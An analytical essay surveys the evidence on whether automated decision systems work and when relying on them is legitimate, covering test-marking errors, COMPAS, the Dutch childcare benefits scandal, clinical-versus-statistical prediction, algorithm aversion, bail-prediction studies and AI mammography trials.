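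They suggest that where nobody can predict success well, an employer or college could set a minimum standard and draw lots among those who meet it. This looks a lot like the random program that passed the audit, but with an open lottery nobody pays for a prediction, and the people who miss out don't think a computer found them unsuitable.

### How often systems fail, and what counts as failing

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* opens with the claim that deployed AI systems often do not work. Its 283 cases don't show how often, because a failure rate requires the number of systems in use, and no such count exists. Dividing 283 by the 800 entries on the list doesn't give a failure rate either, since the list held only incidents and controversies. The cases could make failure seem more common than it is or less, because journalists don't write about software that works, but they also never hear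 about most of the applicants whom a bad hiring tool rejected.

In 2026 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, fined Cambridge English £875,000 over errors in the automated marking of IELTS, another English test that people take for visas. Between August 2023 and September 2025 the marking system processed about 7.7 million tests and gave 62,794 people wrong results for their listening or reading papers, about 0.8% of tests. Cambridge English corrected the results and spent more than £6 million putting things right. The regulator could count the errors because each question had a known right answer. With the ETS voice checks, nobody could look up who had really been speaking, and people were still arguing about the error rates five years later.

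The meaning of "working" is also less clear than it seems. Raji and co-authors consider three definitions and reject them all. They reject fitness for the intended use because some intended uses are impossible, and matching the vendor's specification because the vendor may have specified too little. They reject meeting everyone's expectations because that definition would count almost every ethical complaint about AI as a failure. They instead define failure by example, and their examples are broad. They count a benefits system with no proper appeals process as a failure, even though such a system might be quite accurate.

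This weakens the claim that functionality is a simple question that comes before the contested ones. As with the fraud flag, you have to decide how much harm a false accusation does before you can say whether the system works. Measurement is still very useful, because if the Home Office had known the error rate, it could have had a sensible argument about what rate was acceptable.

### Errors that suit the owner

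Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, accept that vendors exaggerate but think critics who dwell on it are missing the point, because a system that makes many mistakes may still do what its owner wants. Their main example is a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel foreigners' visas over their posts. In their view, the government wants more deportations and wants foreigners to be afraid to speak. A false match adds to the number of deportations. It also adds to the fear, because people who can't predict whom the system will pick have more reason to keep quiet.

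They make a similar argument about wages. The threat of replacing skilled workers with software that is cheap and only somewhat worse can be enough to hold down their pay, much as cheap furniture took part of the market from better furniture.

Blix and Glimmer mostly infer what the owners want from what the systems do, but if every error can count as a hidden success, no evidence could show that a system had simply failed. What an owner does after learning of a mistake is a better guide. Blix and Glimmer describe immigration agents who came to arrest a man over a cancelled student visa, found out that he was a permanent resident, and arrested him anyway. Cambridge English, by contrast, told the regulator about its marking errors and paid for them. An agency that saves money whenever its formula sets an allowance too low is an intermediate case, because the error can persist without anyone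 there wanting it when nobody has much reason to look for it.

The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks exposing a broken system will be enough to stop it, but it is weaker against the view that people should first ask whether the system works. Officials who cancel visas generally have to defend their decisions as accurate, at least in court, and the most direct way to challenge those decisions is to show that the software picks the wrong people.

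### Which claims survive newer systems

The 283 cases end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and some of this no longer applies. The search engine's trouble with negation may well have been fixed. Some language models can now out-argue champion debaters and finish software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so it is no longer reasonable to answer every fear about language models by saying that they don't work.

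Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, restates the findings of Raji and co-authors and extends the argument to language models. Bender, a linguist, traces overtrust to the way we understand language. To make sense of a sentence, we imagine a mind behind it and ask what that person was trying to tell us. We do this by reflex, even when a machine produced the sentence. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements back into questions as a therapist might. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it so that he wouldn't see her conversation. Bender thinks modern chatbots benefit from the same illusion, and that unrelated products benefit from it too when salespeople call them all "AI".

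Bender argues for this rather than testing it, and part of her argument is out of date. She holds that each system sold as AI is built for a single purpose. That is true of software that predicts the shapes of proteins, but one language model can now translate, write code and solve mathematical problems. She also suspects that a model that seems to reason may only be reproducing patterns of words. A benefits agency needs to know how often the model gets its claimants' cases right, and it can find that out by checking a sample, without settling whether the model reasons.

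Her claim that companies infer general abilities from scores on particular tests is stronger, and the uneven results of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks support it. A good model also can't fix mistakes that people make in the rest of the system. The IELTS marking system, whose faults Cambridge English took two years to notice, used no machine learning. Camden (2026) reports in *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* that one fault put the answer keys in the wrong order as they moved between two systems, and another sometimes gave right answers a score of zero because of accents and umlauts.

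Most of the seven flaws in predictive optimization don't depend on how good the model is either. A better model trained on arrests will predict arrests more accurately, but its data will still leave out crimes that nobody recorded, and a defendant may find it even harder to challenge. The definition of predictive optimization fits some newer products less well. If an employer asks a chatbot to rank CVs, nobody has trained it on how past employees performed, so strictly speaking it isn't optimizing a prediction. Some of the objections that Wang and colleagues raise therefore don't apply to her use of the chatbot, but the employer also has even less evidence than HireVue's customers that the top-ranked applicants can do the job.

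## The view that accuracy does not settle the matter

Many objections to hiring tools, fraud scores and voice checks are about errors, and better software could answer them. But some critics think certain automated decisions would be wrong even if the software were perfectly accurate, so validating it wouldn't answer their objection. To tell the two kinds of objection apart, one can ask whether the critic would accept a perfectly accurate system for the same decision.

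A death in the family can leave a driver short of money, and so more likely to make an insurance claim after a minor accident. Many American states still limit how far car insurers may use such events. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, trace these laws to a belief that people shouldn't pay for misfortunes they didn't cause. They think that whether to automate a decision at all, which they call a question of legitimacy, comes before questions about fairness between groups. For example, making face-analysis software equally accurate for every race does nothing for someone who fears that the government will use it to oppress people.

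People who hold this view don't condemn automation in general. When a bank's software wrongly flags a customer for card fraud, the customer usually loses little and the bank bears most of the cost, so hardly anyone thinks the bank needs a moral justification for using it.

### Jailing people for what they will do

Courts that detain people before trial because of a predicted risk need a much better justification. COMPAS scores, among other things, the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new felony if released before trial (Rubel, Castro and Pham, *Algorithms and Autonomy*). It became notorious in 2016, when ProPublica reported that its false-positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had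 found no such gap. He thinks the gap drew attention away from an older debate about whether the state may lock people up for crimes they haven't committed.

Now suppose the tool never makes a mistake. It matters what it is right about, since a perfect forecast of arrests would include people whom the police will arrest for no good reason. But even a perfect forecast of crimes wouldn't justify every detention. Let *H* be the harm the crime would do, *L* the harm that jail does to the defendant, and *p* the probability that she will commit the crime if released. She suffers *L* whether or not the forecast is right, so detention does more good than harm only when

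*p* > *L* / *H*.

If a month in jail is worse than having a bicycle stolen, a court shouldn't jail someone for a month to prevent one bicycle theft, even if it is certain that she would commit the theft.

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure this trade-off by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of various crimes or spend different amounts of time in jail. As Narayanan reports, they found that even short stays do grave harm, so a defendant must pose an extremely high risk of serious crime before detention is justified, and no existing tool can identify such people. This is a strong argument against the tools courts have now, but it is still an argument about accuracy, because a perfect tool would raise *p* to 1, and detention would then pass the test whenever the crime was bad enough.

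The remaining objection is about responsibility: until a defendant acts, she can still decide not to, and a state that jails her because of a prediction treats her as a hazard instead of someone who can make that choice. A defender of detention could answer that governments quarantine people with dangerous infections who have done nothing wrong, and that nobody would stand by if they knew for certain that a murder was coming. That is a good answer when the murder is certain, but courts never have certainty. Even if they did, they could sometimes warn the victim or supervise the defendant instead. Narayanan doesn't take a side on detention, but he complains that too few people are debating it.

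### Reasons and a chance to object

A more general argument is that an authority owes people its reasons and a chance to dispute them. Barocas and colleagues point out that bureaucracies adopted written rules and appeals partly because individual officials are arbitrary. An official can be arbitrary by treating similar people differently, or by consistently applying a senseless rule, like a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Software largely prevents inconsistency, but it can apply a senseless rule to a whole country.

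Perfect accuracy would remove one common reason to appeal, that the authority has its facts wrong. It wouldn't help someone who complains that the authority asked for the wrong facts. In one automated system for allocating home carers, an assessor had to record whether a person had any foot problems, and entered that there were none because the person was an amputee. The answer was accurate, but a human reader would have seen at once that it defeated the purpose of the question. An applicant may also accept every fact in her file and think the rule itself is unjust.

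In practice, too, nobody could know that a system was perfect unless the people it was used to judge could report mistakes. So there is still a case for appeals as software improves, although much of their everyday value comes from correcting errors, and that part shrinks.

### Passing the decision to a machine

Institutions can also use software to avoid answering for what they do. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this "agency laundering". Just as criminals mix illegal cash with a shop's legal income, an institution can mix its own choices with those of a committee or the output of a computer until nobody can tell who decided. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, and when colleagues complain, she says it was the committee's decision. The subject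 may well deserve to go, but she has still done wrong by preventing her colleagues from asking for her reasons.

They set out five conditions for agency laundering and apply them to several cases, including these two.

| Condition | Houston's school district | The court that sentenced Eric Loomis |
|---|---|---|
| It is morally responsible for the matter | It hires and fires teachers | It decides the sentence |
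| It gives something else a causal part in the outcome | It used software called EVAAS in deciding whom to dismiss | The judge referred to COMPAS scores |
| It credits that thing with qualities such as reliability | It said EVAAS reliably measured pupils' progress | Its use of the scores implied that they were useful and fair |
| It thereby obscures its own part | Talk of pupils' progress hid its choice to judge teachers by it | Doubtful, since the judge also gave his own reasons |
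| It therefore fails to account for what happened | It told teachers they were ineffective, which the scores couldn't show | No |

EVAAS scored teachers by their pupils' test results. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such results. Each score also depended on all the others, so nobody could recheck one teacher's score without recalculating everyone's.

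Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had independent grounds for it. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

Houston is a poor test of whether laundering is wrong for reasons other than inaccuracy. The district's explanation was inadequate mainly because the scores were bad, and if EVAAS had measured teaching perfectly, the district would have told the dismissed teachers the truth. The department head is a better example, since she launders her agency even if the committee decides correctly. Similarly, a district that wanted to cut its payroll could avoid responsibility for the dismissals by blaming the software, even if the scores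 were perfect.

Rubel and colleagues may be too generous about Loomis. They admit that the judge could have thought up his reasons after seeing the score, in which case the defendant wasn't given the real explanation. Requiring independent reasons makes laundering harder, but a judge can formally comply by giving reasons thought up afterwards. Rubel thanks the justice who wrote the supreme court's opinion as a mentor, and says this doesn't affect the analysis.

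Some philosophers think learning systems can be so unpredictable that nobody is responsible for what they do. Rubel and colleagues reply that this claim can itself be a way to launder agency. A company that sells a robot toy without properly testing whether it can knock over a toddler may later say that no one could have predicted the accident, but it still chose to sell the toy. A firm can launder agency just as easily without a machine, by blaming a human reviewer who was given too little time.

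### Who chooses the goal

Somebody has to choose what a system should be accurate about. One American health system used software that ranked patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, so the software underestimated their needs. A perfect prediction of costs would have done the same. People usually describe this as developers choosing the wrong target by mistake. Barocas and colleagues add that the health system may have wanted to save money, in which case cost was the right target for a goal that was itself the problem.

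Data can't determine which goal to pursue. Doctors allocating donated organs could aim only to save the most years of life, or they could also consider whether a patient's own choices contributed to the illness. Narayanan says allocation software has favoured the first kind of aim, without much public debate. He also cites Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. The company said it had considered only cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. He thinks how much a shop should do to make up for a history of segregation is a matter for democratic politics.

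This argument applies even to a perfectly accurate system. But it also applies to rules written by people, and automation can make goals easier to see. Barocas and colleagues cite a study of American housing authorities that put veterans ahead of households struggling with particularly high rents and rarely recorded why. To build a predictive model, the officials would have had to name a target, which voters could then have debated.

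Officials often can't name their goals in advance. Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by choosing between actual policies. If they can't tell a programmer how to weigh a veteran's claim against a poor family's, the programmer may pick a target from whatever the database happens to contain. This is a good reason for public control over the target, but not for keeping computers out of every such decision.

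### The whole bureaucracy

Narayanan concludes that it is a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair. In an essay in a 2026 collection, he argues that researchers should study what he calls algorithmic bureaucracies. He means the whole organisation that sets goals, turns them into policies and applies the policies to people, using software for some of the work.

Testing the software alone could not have revealed that white defendants would benefit more overall when Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

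He traces persistent algorithmic harms to three root causes. Sometimes a biased result is a symptom of a broken institution. An employer who has no good way to choose staff will still have none after a vendor makes the hiring software less biased. In other cases, people lack a proper explanation or appeal, and agencies resist providing either, partly because of the cost. The remaining cases involve political disagreements, such as the one over Amazon's deliveries.

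Narayanan supports this with examples, so it is unclear how common each cause is. He admits that campaigns against discrimination got some systems changed, and that it is hard to test whether small fixes delay deeper reforms. His approach also takes more work, because an auditor can measure a model's error rates from a set of records, but has to have judges use the model to learn how they will respond to it.

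### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Narayanan's example of missing protections is the Dutch childcare benefits affair. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped their benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (NL Times, 2020) reports that the office gave them no reasons and treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion.

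The House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that risk-based checks on benefits made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, and that agencies made things worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. The report's English summary doesn't explain how the software calculated the scores or how often they were wrong, so it can't show how many families a better model would have spared.

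A perfect model would not have spared all the parents, because some really had made a mistake on a form. The law made them responsible for getting complicated information right, and officials treated their mistakes as fraud. Software that flagged every parent who had made such a mistake, and no one else, would have ruined more of these families.

Narayanan says people accused by such systems have no opportunity to appeal. In the Netherlands, accused parents could go to court, but this helped them little. Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that an inquiry concluded even judges had a role in leaving parents powerless. The government resigned the following month. A later House of Representatives inquiry found that the administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was and failed to protect people from it.

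Without an effective appeal, an error keeps doing damage. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a case in which fines raised a couple's debt from €30,000 to €170,000 and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Suppose an agency wrongly stops 1,000 families' benefits. If a tribunal restores the money after three months, the families lose a total of 3,000 months of benefit. If it takes five years, they lose 60,000. To reduce that loss to 3,000 months by improving the software alone, the agency would have to cut its mistakes from 1,000 to 50. The real difference is even larger, because debts grow and a family that has lost its home doesn't get it back when the payments resume.

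Redress has also been slow. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government announcement, reports that 69,000 people had applied by March 2026. The state had recognised over 43,000 of them as victims and paid them a little over €40,000 each on average. About 19,000 had asked for further damages, for losses such as a home or a job, and 3,300 had received them. The state may also have compensated too many people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a newspaper report, based on unnamed insiders and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the people compensated weren't really victims. If so, that is nearly half of those recognised.

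The courts have since become more willing to help. As Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) told parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a court in The Hague ruled in November 2026 that the state was liable for the harm to one victim's children. The partisan news site De Dagelijkse Standaard gives the details in *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The state had reclaimed or withheld over €200,000 from the mother, some of it rightly, and took part of her wages from 2017 to 2022. The court called the case exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

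### Whether people do any better

Barocas and colleagues argue that software that replaces an official should have to meet the same requirements as the official, including rules, written reasons and appeals. This is their answer to the objection that human officials also make unexplained decisions that are hard to challenge. They say the objection compares software with a lone official, when it should be compared with an official bound by those requirements. We impose them because a lone official may be as hard to understand as any computer.

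This answer is right about what we should demand, but it assumes that the human procedures work. In the Netherlands, people wrote the harsh law, enforced it and upheld it in court. Removing the risk scores would have left all of that in place. The affair is good evidence that appeals matter, but not that automated decisions need them more than human ones do. If a department's existing appeals are useless, a more accurate system could still benefit the people subject to its decisions.

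Accuracy also affects whether appeals can work. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and its tribunal can hear 5,000 appeals. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the tribunal can hear an appeal against every one. If 20% are wrong, the tribunal will need four years to hear appeals against one year's mistakes, and by then the agency will have made 60,000 more. The Dutch committee that assesses parents' actual losses had a similar backlog. Rijksoverheid said that about 9,000 parents were waiting and that the committee would need another 15 years to assess them all, so the government asked parents to use quicker routes.

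A low error rate can also make it harder for the few people who are still wronged to get a fair hearing. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an official has good reason to doubt anyone who says it is wrong, and will be tempted to dismiss their appeal without reading their evidence.

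## The view that people trust algorithms too little

An agency that refuses to use a good system also harms people, but those people have no software to blame. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year and gets 8% wrong, while a formula would get 5% wrong. By ignoring the formula, the agency makes 300 extra mistakes a year. Nobody can tell which of its 800 mistakes the formula would have avoided, so journalists are unlikely to write about them.

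Some psychologists and economists think that relying on algorithms too little, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse, does more harm than relying on them too much. This view is much older than machine learning and began with comparisons between the judgments of professionals and the results of very simple formulas.

### Formulas against professionals

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Burgess. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes how he took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole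 but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the roughly 20 existing studies that compared a formula's predictions with those of professionals. The formula did at least as well in essentially all of them. Meehl was asking how best to combine facts already collected, and those facts could include human judgments. In one study of electroshock treatment, the formula added up 30 ratings, some of them psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. Among patients who recovered fully, the formula's forecast was right for 90% and the psychiatrists' for 52%.

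Grove and his colleagues later gathered every study they could find that met their criteria, 136 in all, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, professionals were more accurate in eight, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information used in the formula and more. Experience made little difference to their accuracy. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, reports a more modest result, with formulas "somewhat" more accurate.

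Grove and Meehl argue that a formula that has beaten clinicians by 20% in several other places could lose some of that advantage in a new clinic and still be ahead. They find it strange that clinicians worry whether a formula tested elsewhere will suit their own patients, yet make grave decisions every day without checking how often they are right. They allow an exception where there is positive reason to think the new patients are very different. This exception matters for the pre-trial tools used in places with far less violent reoffending than in their training data. Grove and Meehl also suggest an inexpensive test, in which a clerk counts the formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

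Clinicians have also said that they want to change what patients do, not just predict it. Grove and Meehl answer that anyone who picks a treatment is already predicting that it will help. That is true, but the clinician then needs to predict the treatment's effect, and a formula that predicts who will relapse doesn't do that. Grove and Meehl's reply therefore doesn't answer the objection by Wang and colleagues that good predictions may not lead to good decisions.

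The 136 studies are strong evidence about formulas that researchers had checked against known outcomes, but much weaker evidence about a product that nobody has checked. A department that cites them to support an untested fraud score has misunderstood them. In nearly half of the studies, the formula and human judgment were about equally accurate, so the argument for the formula in those cases is mostly about cost. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

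### Losing confidence after a mistake

Professionals kept using their own judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's. In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They had to predict real former students' percentiles in their class from eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. Before making ten paid predictions, they chose whether their pay for all ten would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned them $1.

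Before choosing, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the right answers. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, a third saw both the model's results and their own, and a control group saw neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. In every group, the model would have earned people more than their own predictions, with an overall average of $1.78 against $1.38.

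On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had only watched the model. Seeing their own, larger errors had no clear effect on people's confidence in themselves. The result held up in a second task, predicting how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, even though the model's errors in that task were only about half as large as people's.

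The participants noticed that the admissions model was poor, with predictions off by 22 percentiles on average, but they didn't notice that their own predictions were worse, off by almost 27. If the students were spread evenly across the percentiles, answering "50" every time would have been off by only about 25.

The stakes were tiny, and people had to accept or reject the model for all ten predictions at once. Real officials can often depart from a recommendation in one case and follow it in the next. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. This is a promising way to get people to use a good model, though each modification could also make its prediction worse.

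### When people prefer the algorithm

The 2015 paper found an aversion to the model among people who had seen it make mistakes, while people in the control groups chose the model more often than they chose a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that the paper therefore does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, although other researchers have cited it as proof that they do.

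Logg and colleagues asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. They measured the weight on advice, which is how far someone moved towards the advice as a share of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears 163 and changes her answer to 152 has moved 9 pounds out of 20, a weight of 0.45. Everyone in an experiment got the same number as advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from one or more people.

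| What people estimated | Weight on advice labelled "algorithm" | Weight on the same advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, with advice from one person or an algorithm | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

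In the first weight experiment the advice was only a pound off, so people who trusted it more did better. But they knew almost nothing about its source except that it was an "algorithm", and they would have moved just as far towards a bad number. These results are therefore evidence that people don't generally distrust algorithms, but they don't show that people trust the right ones. A later section covers experiments that test how far people will follow wrong advice.

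People's apparent distrust of algorithms may be mostly overconfidence in their own judgment. Even when advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, people mostly moved their estimates less than halfway toward it, although averaging two equally informed guesses usually beats either alone. Their preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of someone else's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts, the sort of people agencies employ to make decisions, gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

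*In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when they had to choose between a human decision-maker and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many became more favourable to the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others didn't change their view.

### Judges and the defendants nobody observed

Bail hearings let researchers compare algorithms with experienced professionals making real decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including about 758,000 defendants whom a judge had to release or jail before trial. They trained a model on past cases to predict who would fail to return to court, using each defendant's charge, criminal record and age. Then they simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk first.

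In one simulation, this rule reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing a larger share of defendants, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Missing court was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, but the researchers also found reductions in other crimes, including violent ones. The judges seemed to misjudge the riskiest defendants especially. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

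Nobody knows, however, what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 200 defendants look identical in the records. Judges release 100 of them, and ten miss court. The judges may have jailed the other 100 because of something that isn't in the records, such as a defendant saying in court that he planned to leave the state. If 40 of them would have missed court, but the simulation assumes ten, as in the released group, a model that recommends releasing them all will look much better than it is.

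Kleinberg and his co-authors dealt with this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they can let the model choose ten of them to jail. If the remaining 80 miss fewer court dates than the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better than the strict judge, and the comparison uses only defendants whose behaviour was observed. The model passed this test. But the test can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail, so the largest claimed reductions in jailing depend more heavily on estimates.

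The model may also be better at a narrower task than the one judges think they have. A judge may care more about violence than missed court dates, or about whether a defendant will lose her children if she goes to jail. The researchers checked several such possibilities and still found gains, but they couldn't check every reason a judge might have. The gains were also simulated, and no New York judge had to use the model. In Kentucky, real judges responded to risk scores differently across counties.

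Stevenson and Mayson's survey on the harm of jail raises a different problem, which is that ranking defendants by risk doesn't show how many to jail. If even short stays in jail do grave harm, as their respondents thought, courts should use the model's advantage to free more people rather than to prevent more missed court dates. Even then, a reduction of 41.9% would leave more than half of the detentions in place, and most of these might still be unjustified. Even in the riskiest group, over 40% of the people whom judges released came back to court. A court could therefore follow a better forecast than any judge's and still jail far too many people. Some objections apply however accurate the forecast is, including that a court may have no right to jail anyone for a predicted crime.

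### What happens when professionals overrule the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

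*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of child-welfare workers, is much more favourable to human judgment. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help them decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. If the county had let the software decide alone, more of the faulty scores would have determined whether a family was investigated.

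The two findings can be reconciled. The hotline staff had heard the caller and could look at the family's history, so they had some way to notice when a number didn't fit. Meehl recognised this advantage in 1954. A formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema may be right in most weeks, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The successful judges seem to have overruled the algorithm for the same kind of reason. They were more likely than the others to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

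The unsuccessful judges may have seen too many cases as exceptions. This suggests that an office should encourage staff to overrule a score when they know a relevant fact that the software doesn't, and discourage them from overruling it after weighing the same facts again. But the studies measure different things. De-Arteaga and her colleagues compared how staff treated right and wrong scores, which doesn't tell us whether their overrides were right on average, because a hotline worker could be good at spotting corrupted scores and still do harm by overruling sound ones.

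### Systems that do better in ordinary work

A formula that outperforms professionals on old records may not improve decisions once people start using it. The strongest recent evidence that some systems do help comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI. The software rated each woman's images for risk, and most images then needed only one radiologist. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

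Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. But a 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet* found that women screened with AI had no more cancers diagnosed between screenings than women screened without it, so fewer readings don't seem to have caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours. In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't. The radiologists chose when to use it, so this comparison is less reliable than the Swedish one.

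A hospital would now need a good reason to keep two human readers for every woman's scan because it distrusted software. But radiologists remained involved in both countries, so neither study shows that the software would do better alone. In the charity experiment, an AI raised about three times as much real money as professional canvassers, but the conversations took place in a paid study. The Swedish hospitals have reason to trust their software because it was tested in a trial, but evidence this good is still unusual for the welfare and policing systems that cause most of the worry about overtrust.

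### Better than what?

The main lesson of this research is that critics should compare a system with whatever it would replace. Narayanan, who doubts that many automated hiring tools work, concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective either, so an employer may lose little by switching. But the weakness of interviews is a poor reason to buy the software. One video-interview tool gave a candidate much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind her. An employer with two bad methods could use the cheaper one, or admit that neither finds the best applicant.

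Comparing the software with staff takes more evidence than testing the software alone, because the agency also has to measure how often its staff are wrong. An agency that has measured neither error rate can't tell whether its staff trust the system too much or too little.

An office can also trust the same score both too little and too much. Suppose that in the office using the imaginary fraud system, which flags 590 people, 95 of them guilty, one in ten of the files that caseworkers choose by instinct involves fraud. A caseworker who ignores the flags and reviews 590 files of her own choosing will find about 59 cases of fraud instead of 95, so she trusts the system too little. Her manager, who has set the software to stop payments automatically whenever a flag appears, trusts it too much. The flags are more accurate than his staff, but he has still cut off payments to 495 honest people.

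## What ethical and political attention has followed in practice

The four views disagree about what people should worry about. It is hard to find out what people have worried about in practice, because most studies sort AI problems by topic, such as privacy or cyberattacks, and one topic can include both powerful systems and broken ones. It helps to sort the worries by what would make them go away. A worry is about capability if it would go away once people learned that the system didn't work, like the fear of cameras that can follow a journalist across a city. It is about failure if it would go away once the system worked perfectly, like a student's fear that voice software will mistake her for a cheat. Some worries would remain in either case, such as the complaint that an agency won't give its reasons.

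### Ethics guidelines

Companies and governments published dozens of ethics guidelines for AI in the late 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collects 84 of them and groups their contents into eleven principles.

| Principle | Guidelines that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
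| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Doing good | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

None of the review's eleven principles is that a system should do its job. Raji and co-authors cite the review as evidence that guideline writers assume AI works. They point out that only one guideline asked for AI to fulfil public expectations rather than to be understandable.

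The review is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The ideas grouped under the table's principles don't include accuracy, reliability or validity, so a guideline could have required accurate software without adding to any of the totals. Outside the table, Jobin and colleagues describe guidelines that call for tests, audits and accurate data. They mention the guideline on public expectations while discussing how to win people's trust. Some other writers hoped to win it by making AI easier to understand, but they may also have wanted AI to work.

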